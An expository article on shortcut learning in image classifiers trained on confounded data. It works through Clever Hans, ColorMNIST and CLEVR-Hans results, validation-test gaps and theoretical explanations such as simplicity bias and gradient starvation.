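# Shortcut learning in classifiers trained on confounded data, and how concept-level representations expose it

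## What is a shortcut, and why does ordinary validation miss it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model learns a rule that gives the right answers on the data at hand, but for a reason its developers did not intend. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or X-ray scans into a fixed set of classes. Developers supply examples labeled with the correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The labels don't include the reason each answer is correct. If an irrelevant feature accompanies a class throughout the examples, a rule that uses only that feature will match the labels as well as the intended rule.

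The classic case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic and read numbers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that with number cards the horse was right in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. Hans was watching for a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head and stopped tapping when it came.

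Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, helped bring the name "Clever Hans" into machine learning. They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. One of them, built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried and which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the model's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, hardly reacted to the missing tag. However, it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image, and neither model's fault could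 be seen from its test scores.

### The definition

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on tests resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from three other kinds of rule. Most possible rules do not even fit the training examples. Others overfit, meaning they fit those examples but fail on new ones from the same source. Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back part of the data and scoring the model on it. Shortcuts pass this check but fail when the data change in a systematic way, while the rule the developers intended works in both cases.

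Their illustration is a set of simple pictures, each showing a star or a moon. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network sorts new pictures of this kind with ease, then drops to random guessing once the positions vary freely, because it had learned where the objects sit and not what shape they have. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a shorter account for general readers, three of the same researchers put the point bluntly. Position and shape both solve the task as set, so nobody has grounds to expect the network to prefer shape. (In practice training often does favour one rule over another, depending on how easy each is to learn.)

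### Confounders, clean data and counterexamples

The star's position is a confounder, which many papers on shortcut learning define as a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but is not part of the rule for that class. Data are confounded when the confounder accompanies the class, and clean (also "non-confounded" or "deconfounded") when it varies independently of the class, so that a star is as likely to appear in one corner as in another. A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, such as a star at the top left. Even an imperfect association can do harm, as the source tags show.

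Researchers in causal inference use "confounder" more strictly, for a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains the difference with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and a classifier tends to go by the background. If a bird's characteristics determine both its habitat and its category, then those characteristics are the causal confounder, and the water behind the bird is one of their effects. In the looser usage, people call the water the confounder.

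The survey recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, which would be tidier. But the papers on CLEVR-Hans, a set of synthetic images built to study such failures, use the looser sense throughout, and they would be harder to follow if the reader had to substitute a different word.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted the classifier to do, and the training data do not contain that information. For example, someone who wanted a program to recognise habitats from the survey's same bird photographs would treat the water as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction.

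### A worked case: coloured digits

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) describes an experiment on ColorMNIST, a coloured version of MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, so all the nines share one colour and all the zeros another. The test images shuffle or invert this pairing. A simple convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of network for images, was trained to name the digit and scored 100% on the training set but 23% on the test set. In one example the network mistook a zero for a nine, and the zero had the colour that all the nines had in training.

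With ten digits, random guessing would score about 10%. A rule that used only colour would also score about 10% if the test colours were assigned at random, and 0% if every digit had another digit's colour. The network scored 23%, higher than either, which suggests that it had learned a little about shape. Stammer and colleagues' conclusion that it relied "largely" on colour therefore seems accurate.

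If the developers had followed the usual practice and set aside a random tenth of the training images for validation, those images would have the same confound, with each digit in its usual colour. Stammer and colleagues do not report a validation score, but a network that identified digits by colour would classify all of these images correctly, and so would one that identified them by shape. A validation score depends only on a model's answers, so it would be the same whichever rule the network had learned.

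A larger validation set would not help, because the scores depend on the share of counterexamples in it. If that share is *e*, a perfect version of the intended rule scores 100% and a pure shortcut scores 100% minus *e*. In the coloured digits *e* is zero, so both score 100%. If one image in a hundred were a counterexample, the shortcut would still score 99%, and few developers would suspect from that score that the classifier could not read digits. The errors would look ordinary unless someone examined them and noticed that all the misclassified images had unusual colours.

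Real data sets have the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues point out that opportunities for shortcuts remain even when a data set grows by orders of magnitude, because large collections also contain systematic biases. A random split then copies those biases into both the training and validation sets. Validation on such a split can catch a model that has memorised its training examples, but it misses a shortcut that also works on the validation images. The colour rule, for example, generalises very well to new images coloured in the same way.

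### Concepts and the concept bottleneck model

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but finding out what it relied on requires some view of the decision itself. One approach is to have the model represent its input as concepts, which are properties people can name, such as a colour, a shape or a size, and decide from those. A concept encoding is the list of concept values that a model extracts from an input. For one coloured digit, it might be "red, one closed loop, one straight stroke". A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts these values from the image and then predicts the class from the values alone. The second step is often a linear classifier, which gives every concept a weight for each class and adds up the weights. If a CBM had learned the colour rule, a person who inspected it should find a large weight on "red" for whichever digit was red in training. A CBM can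 still learn the shortcut, because "red" is a concept like any other, but the design may make the shortcut easier to notice.

### The validation-test gap

A more direct check is to score the model on clean data as well. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, measure robustness to shortcuts by the validation-test gap:

gap = accuracy on a confounded validation set − accuracy on a clean test set

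Stammer and colleagues used this comparison in 2021. They argue that if a model does well on the confounded validation set and badly on the clean test set, it is fair to assume that it uses the confounder. Pfungst reasoned in much the same way, and the difference in his tests with number cards was 90 points. For the coloured digits, the difference is 77 points, using the training score because the validation score is missing. A model that follows the intended rule should score about the same on both sets if they differ only in the confounder.

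Measuring the gap requires clean test data. The makers of a synthetic data set can produce such data because they planted the confounder themselves. With photographs, someone usually has to suspect the confounder first. Nobody could have assembled a test set without source tags, for example, before knowing that the tags were there. Occasionally, data from a new source reveal a confounder that nobody had suspected. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The problem was found only because someone tested the classifier on scans from other hospitals.

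Test data that are only partly clean can make the gap look smaller than it is. In Pfungst's experiments, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials it was unclear whether the horse could see the questioner. The horse answered 72% of these correctly, against 24% of the 25 trials in which it certainly could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, which made the horse appear to be right about 53% of the time without any visible cue. When Pfungst used larger blinders and kept the doubtful trials separate, the horse was right in 89% of trials when it saw the questioner and in 6% when it did not.

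The gap between validation and test accuracy can also mislead, because it shrinks when validation accuracy falls as well as when test accuracy rises. A program that guesses at random has no gap. Turan and colleagues' results include a less extreme case. They trained three models on CLEVR-Hans7, the seven-class version of CLEVR-Hans, with no clean images in the training data. One was a linear CBM. Another was a CBM whose second step is nonlinear, so it can respond to combinations of concepts. The last was their own method, the Neural Concept Verifier, in which one network selects a small set of concepts for each image and another classifies the image from those concepts alone. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

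| Model | Validation accuracy, confounded (%) | Test accuracy, clean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CBM | 90.37 | 85.27 | 5.10 |
| Nonlinear CBM | 98.09 | 90.69 | 7.40 |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 98.38 | 92.23 | 6.15 |

The linear CBM is the most robust of the three models when robustness is measured by the gap between validation and test accuracy, but it is also the least accurate on clean test images, by more than five points. Its test accuracy is 5.4 points lower than the nonlinear CBM's and its validation accuracy is 7.7 points lower, so its gap is smaller only because its validation accuracy dropped more.

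The same paper includes a run on CLEVR-Hans7 without confounders. Even there the linear CBM reaches only 89.12%, while the nonlinear one reaches 97.83%. Most of the linear model's mistakes therefore have little to do with shortcuts, because adding up weights is too simple an operation for some of the class rules. Confounded training does seem to have lowered the linear model's clean test accuracy less, by about 4 points against 7 for the nonlinear CBM. But choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that makes more mistakes on clean images, so the gap is of little use without the two accuracies beside it.

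## What happens when a classifier is trained on CLEVR-Hans?

In 2021, Stammer and colleagues introduced CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of solid objects on a plain surface. They built it with the software behind CLEVR, a 2017 data set for testing whether programs can reason about pictures. Each object in a CLEVR scene is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. A scene normally holds three to ten objects.

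### The class rules and the planted confounders

An image's class depends on which combination of objects it contains. The smaller version of the data set, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, two of which are confounded.

| Class | Rule | Confounder in training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The large cube has a random colour |
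| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The two confounders have no exceptions in the training and validation sets. In the test set, the class rules stay the same but the confounders vary.

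Any image may contain some of the objects that define another class. For example, a scene from class 2 can include a large gray cube as long as it doesn't also include a large cylinder. A network that relied only on the presence of something gray, or of a large gray cube, would therefore make mistakes during training. The shortcut that fits the training data is "a large gray cube and a large cylinder", which adds to the intended rule the condition that the cube must be gray. In the coloured digits, by contrast, colour alone was enough to classify every training image correctly.

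The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes and 21,000 training images. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, in *CLEVR Hans*, the data set's public code repository, list its rules. Three of the classes come from CLEVR-Hans3, and the four new ones involve counting and position:

- Class 3 has a small cyan object in front of two red objects. The cyan object is always a cube in training and validation, and can have any shape in the test set.
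- Class 4 has at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one.
- Class 5 has three spheres in the left half of the image. In a tenth of its images there are also three metal cylinders in the right half.
- Class 6 has three metal cylinders in the right half.

The paper counts four of the seven classes as confounded, but the class descriptions include a feature that changes in the test set for only three of them: the gray cube, the metal sphere and the cyan cube. The fourth may be class 5, where one variant makes up 90% of the images. That proportion is the same in all three sets, so it should not contribute to a gap between validation and test performance.

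The repository keeps the rules for the confounded images and the rules for the clean test images in separate files. Researchers can edit these files to render their own versions of the dataset, with different confounders or none.

### Why the colour cannot be cut out

In most earlier data sets of this kind, the confounder is in a separate part of the image. Decoy-MNIST, for instance, adds a coloured spot in the corner of each digit image. A developer who finds such a spot, or a source tag like the one on the horse photographs, can cover it or train the model to ignore that region.

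The gray in CLEVR-Hans covers the same pixels as the cube, so masking them removes both the confounder and one of the two objects that define the class. The same is true of the metal sphere, because its material is visible only in how its surface reflects light. A model that relies on the gray and a model that follows the intended rule can therefore both be expected to attend to the cube. Of the earlier data sets that Stammer and colleagues compare with theirs, only ColorMNIST has a confounder that shares its pixels with the object to be classified, and its images contain only one digit each.

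### Results without correction

Stammer and colleagues trained two models using only the class labels. One was a CNN that works directly on the pixels, and the other was a neuro-symbolic model that turns the image into a table of objects and their attributes, then classifies from the table. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, and the figures below are averages over the five runs.

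| Data set | Model | Validation accuracy, confounded (%) | Test accuracy, clean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | CNN | 99.55 | 70.34 | 29.21 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Neuro-symbolic | 98.55 | 81.71 | 16.84 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | CNN | 96.09 | 84.50 | 11.59 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Neuro-symbolic | 96.88 | 90.97 | 5.91 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the CNN scores one point higher than the other model on the validation set but eleven points lower on the clean test images. Developers usually choose between models by validation score, so they would have picked the CNN.

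From each training run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, a measure of error on the validation set. That set was confounded too, so selecting by this loss could not favour a version that had learned the intended rule.

The neuro-symbolic model did better on clean images in both data sets. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the relevant properties are easier to use when the model receives them as separate entries in a table. The model's gap of nearly 17 points on CLEVR-Hans3 is still large, so describing a scene by its objects and attributes does not by itself prevent a shortcut.

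### The colour did the damage

An overall accuracy of 70% could mean that the CNN struggled a little with every class or that it failed completely on one. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model assigns images of each true class to each possible class, separates these cases. Stammer and colleagues print one for the CNN on the clean test images of CLEVR-Hans3, with each row as a share of the images in that class:

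| True class | Predicted class 1 | Predicted class 2 | Predicted class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gray cube in training) | 12% | 71% | 16% |
| 2 (metal sphere in training) | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 3 (not confounded) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nearly all of the errors are in class 1. The CNN recognised 12% of those images, and that number is informative. CLEVR has eight colours, so if the test set uses them equally often, one large cube in eight (12.5%) is still gray by chance. A model that insisted on a gray cube and made no other mistakes would have a test accuracy of

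(12.5 + 100 + 100) / 3 ≈ 70.8%

The CNN averaged 70.34%, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points between runs. This consistency is probably not a coincidence. The network seems to have learned gray as a requirement in every run.

The average accuracy obscures how badly the CNN does on some images. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and confounder value that the model handles worst. Here that group would be the class 1 images with a cube of another colour. Stammer and colleagues do not break the results down by colour, but if the CNN recognised the gray cubes in the test set as reliably as it did in validation, they would account for all of its correct answers in class 1, and its accuracy on the other cubes would be close to zero.

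The material confounder had much less effect. If half of the small spheres in the test set are rubber, a model that required them to be metal would miss about half of class 2, but the CNN missed only 3%. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the material "does not appear to be a difficulty" for the CNN.

The scores suggest that the CNN learned the intended rule for class 2, but they don't prove it. The network must assign every image to a class, and it assigned 71% of class 1 images to class 2. Class 2 may have become its default for scenes with neither a gray cube and cylinder nor the two coloured spheres of class 3. It would then classify an image with a rubber sphere correctly even if it had learned nothing about spheres. The CNN's accuracy on class 2 falls to 88% in CLEVR-Hans7, which has more classes. This drop is consistent with class 2 being a default but doesn't confirm it, since the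 seven-class task may be harder for other reasons.

The neuro-symbolic model also made most of its errors on class 1, but it depended less strictly on colour. It classified 52.98% of those images correctly on average, far more than the 12.5% expected if it had always required gray. The standard deviation was 9.60 points, so the reliance on gray varied considerably between runs. The model's confusion matrix shows 72% for class 1, about two standard deviations above the average, and presumably comes from one of the better runs. The average is therefore the safer figure to compare with the CNN's 12%.

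### Why the gap is smaller with seven classes

The CNN's gap falls from 29 points on CLEVR-Hans3 to under 12 on CLEVR-Hans7, even though the larger data set has more confounded classes and more complicated rules. Stammer and colleagues were surprised that the models did better on the classes both versions share. Their explanation is that a large gray cube can appear on its own in images of other classes. CLEVR-Hans7 has 18,000 training images from outside class 1, compared with 6,000 in CLEVR-Hans3, so the network is trained on many more gray cubes that do not indicate class 1 and may give the colour less weight.

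This explanation is plausible for class 1, where the CNN's accuracy rises from 12% to 43% and the neuro-symbolic model's from 72% to 78% in the printed matrices. It is less convincing as a general account, because the improvement does not extend to the other two shared classes. The CNN gets worse on class 2, and the remaining figures barely change. The additional gray cubes also do not rule out the shortcut, because a large gray cube together with a large cylinder still occurs only in class 1. The researchers did not test the explanation separately, for instance by adding gray cubes to the three-class version.

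Much of the change also comes from averaging, because class 1 makes up a third of the test images in CLEVR-Hans3 but a seventh in CLEVR-Hans7. The CNN's errors on class 1 lower its overall accuracy by 29.3 points in CLEVR-Hans3 (88% of a third) and by 8.1 points in CLEVR-Hans7 (57% of a seventh). If it had still recognised only 12% of class 1, the loss in CLEVR-Hans7 would have been 12.6 points. The smaller share of class 1 therefore accounts for about 17 of the 21 points of difference, and better recognition of class 1 accounts for only about 4.

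Another part of the difference comes from the CNN's validation score, which is 3.5 points lower on CLEVR-Hans7. Some of its errors there are unrelated to the confounders. For example, a tenth of the class 5 images also satisfy the rule for class 6, and the CNN assigns 4% of class 5 images to class 6.

All this makes the two versions hard to compare by their gaps. On CLEVR-Hans7, the CNN still misclassified more than half of the class 1 images, even though its overall test accuracy was 84.50%.

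### Could a model have learned the intended rules?

Poor test scores would be weak evidence of a shortcut if the task were too hard. Telling metal from rubber on a small object is not easy, especially since Stammer and colleagues shrank the images from 320 by 480 pixels to 128 by 128.

Turan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, on versions of CLEVR-Hans without the confounders. Over 20 runs, it averaged 97.87% on the three-class version and 98.71% on the seven-class version. Networks of this general type can therefore learn to sort these scenes when the training data include cubes of every colour.

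In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) gave their system the class rules as logic programs, which are lists of if-then statements that a computer can apply to facts. The system identifies the objects in an image and estimates how likely each fact about them is, such as "object 3 is red". It then works out which class rule those facts satisfy. The system did not learn its rules from the confounded images, so it could not pick up the gray cube as a condition.

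On CLEVR-Hans3 the system scored 98.18% in validation and 98.40% in testing, so its gap is slightly negative. The validation score also shows that the intended rule fitted the confounded data about as well as the shortcut did, even though the CNN learned the shortcut. This was in doubt because Stammer and colleagues state that a large *gray* cube and a large cylinder never appear together outside class 1. If only the gray version had been kept out of the other classes, some training images in classes 2 and 3 might contain a large red cube with a large cylinder. Their labels would contradict the intended rule, and requiring gray would have been correct. But the supplied rules matched the labels on 98% of the confounded validation images, and they cannot have required gray, or they would have failed on the test set. Such contradictions must therefore be rare at most.

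The results on CLEVR-Hans7 were weaker, at 93.60% in validation and 92.19% in testing. The rules were fixed in advance, so the most likely cause is mistakes in recognising objects or their positions, and the 1.4-point gap between the two sets cannot come from a shortcut in the rules. A gap this small on this data set is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but the CNN's gap was eight times as large.

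These comparisons are limited because the systems differ in more than their training data. Both image networks used images of 128 by 128 pixels, but Turan and colleagues' ResNet-18 started from weights already trained on other images. Stammer and colleagues describe no such pretraining. They used a ResNet-34 and removed its last six convolutional layers because the full network produced heatmaps that were too coarse for images of this size. Shindo and colleagues used an entirely different architecture and pretrained its object recognition on the original CLEVR scenes.

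The 27.5-point gap between 97.87% and 70.34% therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the confounder. The CNN's own results are stronger evidence of its effect, because the network scored 99.55% on confounded images and made nearly all of its test errors in the class whose cube had changed colour.

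## Why does training settle on the shortcut rather than the intended rule?

In the CLEVR-Hans training images, the rules "a large cube and a large cylinder" and "a large gray cube and a large cylinder" match the same scenes. Training lowers a network's loss, and two networks that follow these rules with equal confidence have the same loss. The data therefore do not determine which rule the network learns, which is called underdetermination.

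Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture and on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. In the stars and moons example, the network that learned to classify by position was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from the optimiser. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found a bias towards simple functions even in untrained networks with random weights.

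### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the label *y* is either +1 or −1. The intended feature is x₁ = y, so it has size 1. The shortcut is x₂ = 3y, so it has size 3. Both always agree with the label. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the class from the sign of *s*. The usual optimiser is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and each step changes the weights by

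(Δw₁, Δw₂) = η · p · (1, 3)

where η is the step size and p = 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class.

Every step raises w₂ three times as much as w₁, so if both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training. With weights *c* and 3*c*, the intended feature contributes *c* to the score and the shortcut contributes 3*c* × 3 = 9*c*. When the two features indicate different classes, the score favours the wrong class by 8*c*, so the model is wrong every time. More training increases *c*, which makes these wrong predictions more confident.

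The weights (10*c*, 0) use only the intended feature and give every training example the same score as before, so they have the same loss. Gradient descent from zero never reaches them, because every training example pushes both weights in the same direction. Their length is also greater, at 10*c* compared with about 3.2*c* for the weights that gradient descent finds.

The sizes in this example are arbitrary. If someone divided the shortcut feature by three before training, each feature would contribute half of the score. Nobody sets feature sizes by hand in an image, and the main explanations of shortcut learning differ on what plays the role of size.

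### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks rely on whichever feature allows the simplest decision boundary. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a nearly linear rule based on colour misclassifies only polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

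To test this, Shah and colleagues stacked pairs of small pictures. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and one network reached 95.4% from the vehicles alone. Four standard image networks trained on the full pictures all reached 100%. The researchers then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the vehicles had essentially no effect on the networks' scores, but replacing the digits reduced the scores to chance level.

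Simplicity even outweighed accuracy in a further experiment with artificial data. One simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and many complex features each predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on all of them scored about 95% and relied only on the simple feature, although the same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that feature. An extensive search over training settings did not change the networks' reliance on the simple feature.

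Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such evidence comes from partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a "feature". The claim that networks ignore the vehicles completely may also be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral analysis to the stacked pictures, treating the top ranks as the most important features, and reports that networks do generally learn features of the vehicle half. The two findings are compatible if a network can hold information about the vehicles that does not affect its final answer.

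In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a small network whose intended rule is XOR, meaning that the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. No linear rule can capture XOR, but a third input serves as a linear shortcut. They prove that training picks up the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to have learned XOR if the shortcut were absent. When such examples make up a constant share of the data, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the shortcut.

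Another version of the idea treats learning as compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the better fit to the data outweighs the extra complexity. More data can therefore help, but only if the complex feature fits the data better. On fully confounded data both rules fit equally well, so the learner should keep the simpler one however much data there is.

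In CLEVR-Hans, though, it is not obvious which rule is simpler. The shortcut takes more words to state, so a bias towards short descriptions would favour the intended rule. Simplicity bias can explain the CNN's behaviour only if "simple" means simple to compute from pixels. Gray may be easier to detect that way than the edges and corners of a cube.

### Gradient starvation

A feature that the network learns quickly can also stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Their theory covers networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and the one used in the worked example.

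The factor *p*, which scales every update, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the network learns to classify an example correctly. Once a strong feature has raised an example's score to 5 in favour of the correct class, *p* is about 0.007, so the example changes the weights about 75 times less than at first. Features that the network has not yet learned then get very little further training from that example. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, so a reader can get every position right by following the arrows and has no reason to learn chess.

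This explanation suggests keeping the scores small so that examples continue to influence training. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the network's output and called the method spectral decoupling. They tested it on a two-class version of the coloured digits, in which the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that followed the digit shapes perfectly would score 75%.

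| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour rule. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks trained on coloured images scored 9.4%. With digits present, the penalised network's response to shape usually outweighed its response to colour. This agrees with the chess example, where following the arrows does no harm in itself, but the reader never learns chess. However, the researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, and developers who do not yet know about a shortcut have no such data.

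The penalty also depends on counterexamples, which both training sets had. In the worked example, the two features never vary separately, so the penalty would limit *c* but leave the weights in the ratio 1 to 3. In that example, the shortcut dominates from the first step, before starvation could occur.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a further limit. They analyse linear networks trained on clusters of examples, where the clusters that contain the shortcut are much larger than the others. As the penalty on the output grows, the decision boundary approaches the one produced by squared-error loss, which also favours the shortcut. Their formula for the weight on a cluster's direction, simplified for perpendicular clusters whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, is

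weight = π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the spread of examples within the clusters. Suppose two shortcut clusters each hold 45% of the data and two clusters of counterexamples each hold 5%. If σ² is 1, the weight for a shortcut cluster is 6.5 times as large as for a cluster of counterexamples. If σ² is 0.01, it is only 1.2 times as large. A shortcut can therefore dominate even when the scores stay small, provided the examples within each cluster vary enough. The proof covers only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small nonlinear one. Starvation seems to be a real contributor to shortcut learning, but it cannot be the only cause.

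### Geometric and statistical skews

In both explanations so far, the shortcut has some advantage in simplicity or strength. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models use shortcuts even without such an advantage. In the tasks it studies, a linear rule on the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, while the shortcut has exceptions.

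The analysis starts with four points. The intended feature always equals *y*, while the shortcut equals *y* with probability *p* < 1 and −*y* otherwise (this *p* is unrelated to the one in the worked example). Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest gap. For these four points, that classifier gives the shortcut no weight, so something else must lead real models to use it.

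One cause is a geometric skew. Real examples of a class vary, and a larger collection includes more difficult ones, so a classifier needs larger weights to separate all of them by a fixed margin. It can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority of examples and the intended feature for the few exceptions. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights for a given margin, so it does exactly this. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight is at least

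1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

where ‖w_min‖ is the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by the intended feature alone and ‖w_all‖ is the size needed for the whole data set. If the first is a sixteenth of the second, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then changes a score by at least 1, which is enough to wipe out a margin of 1. As exceptions disappear, the bound approaches 1.

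The other cause is a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. In the four-point example, the first step raises the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 if the shortcut is right 90% of the time. Later steps undo this slowly, because the updates shrink as the scores grow. The shortcut's share of the score falls roughly as 1/ln *t* with training time *t*, so halving the share it had after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

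Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second effect by copying images. They built a data set in which every image appeared once with the shortcut agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. But networks trained on the data with copies relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and photographs of objects. Neither simplicity nor the geometry of the data can explain this difference, since both were identical in the two data sets.

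### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature that earlier work often mixed: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They measure shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier does, since some reliance on a useful feature is reasonable.

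In experiments on artificial data, the intended feature was right 90% of the time, but networks still favoured a shortcut that was right 85% of the time if its signal was 64 times as strong. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Similarly, in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when it was less predictive.

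They also found little bias in linear models, which appears to contradict the worked example. The difference probably lies in the data. Their classes overlap, so no linear rule fits every example and the loss has a single best setting of the weights. Making a feature three times as large just makes its learned weight a third as large. In the worked example, many settings fit perfectly, and the path from the starting point determines which one training reaches. Their proof that linear networks are unbiased does not rule out the worked example's bias toward larger features. It covers only whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, and under their approximation a linear network's function can have only one shape. That function still weights each feature by its size, so equally predictive features of sizes 1 and 3 would again contribute in the ratio 1 to 9.

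Hermann and colleagues reduced the availability of the background in bird photographs by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background. Lim and colleagues later proposed measuring availability in real images by how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that a network learns fastest. In the bird photographs and a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. In digit images with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7. For the photographs, though, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result describes a shortcut that was already known and could not have been used to predict it.

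### Why colour and not material?

The CNN trained on CLEVR-Hans3 misclassified most images in which the cube was not gray, but hardly any from the class with the metal sphere. The explanations above came from other data, so applying them to this result is an inference.

Geometric and statistical skews don't explain the difference. Neither confounder has exceptions in training, so on that basis the CNN should have adopted both. Simplicity and availability fit better. Gray covers the whole surface of the cube, while metal shows mainly in highlights and reflections. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks often learn from a few coarse patterns in an image even though the many fine ones predict the label better. A uniform colour is a coarse pattern, while a highlight on a small sphere is a fine one, especially after Stammer and colleagues shrank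 the images.

Gradient starvation is another possible explanation. If the CNN defaulted to class 2, it would already classify the class 2 training images correctly and have little left to learn from them about spheres or metal. The same could apply to the neuro-symbolic model, which also made most of its errors on class 1. That model classifies from a table of attributes, so the number of pixels a colour or material covers should matter much less.

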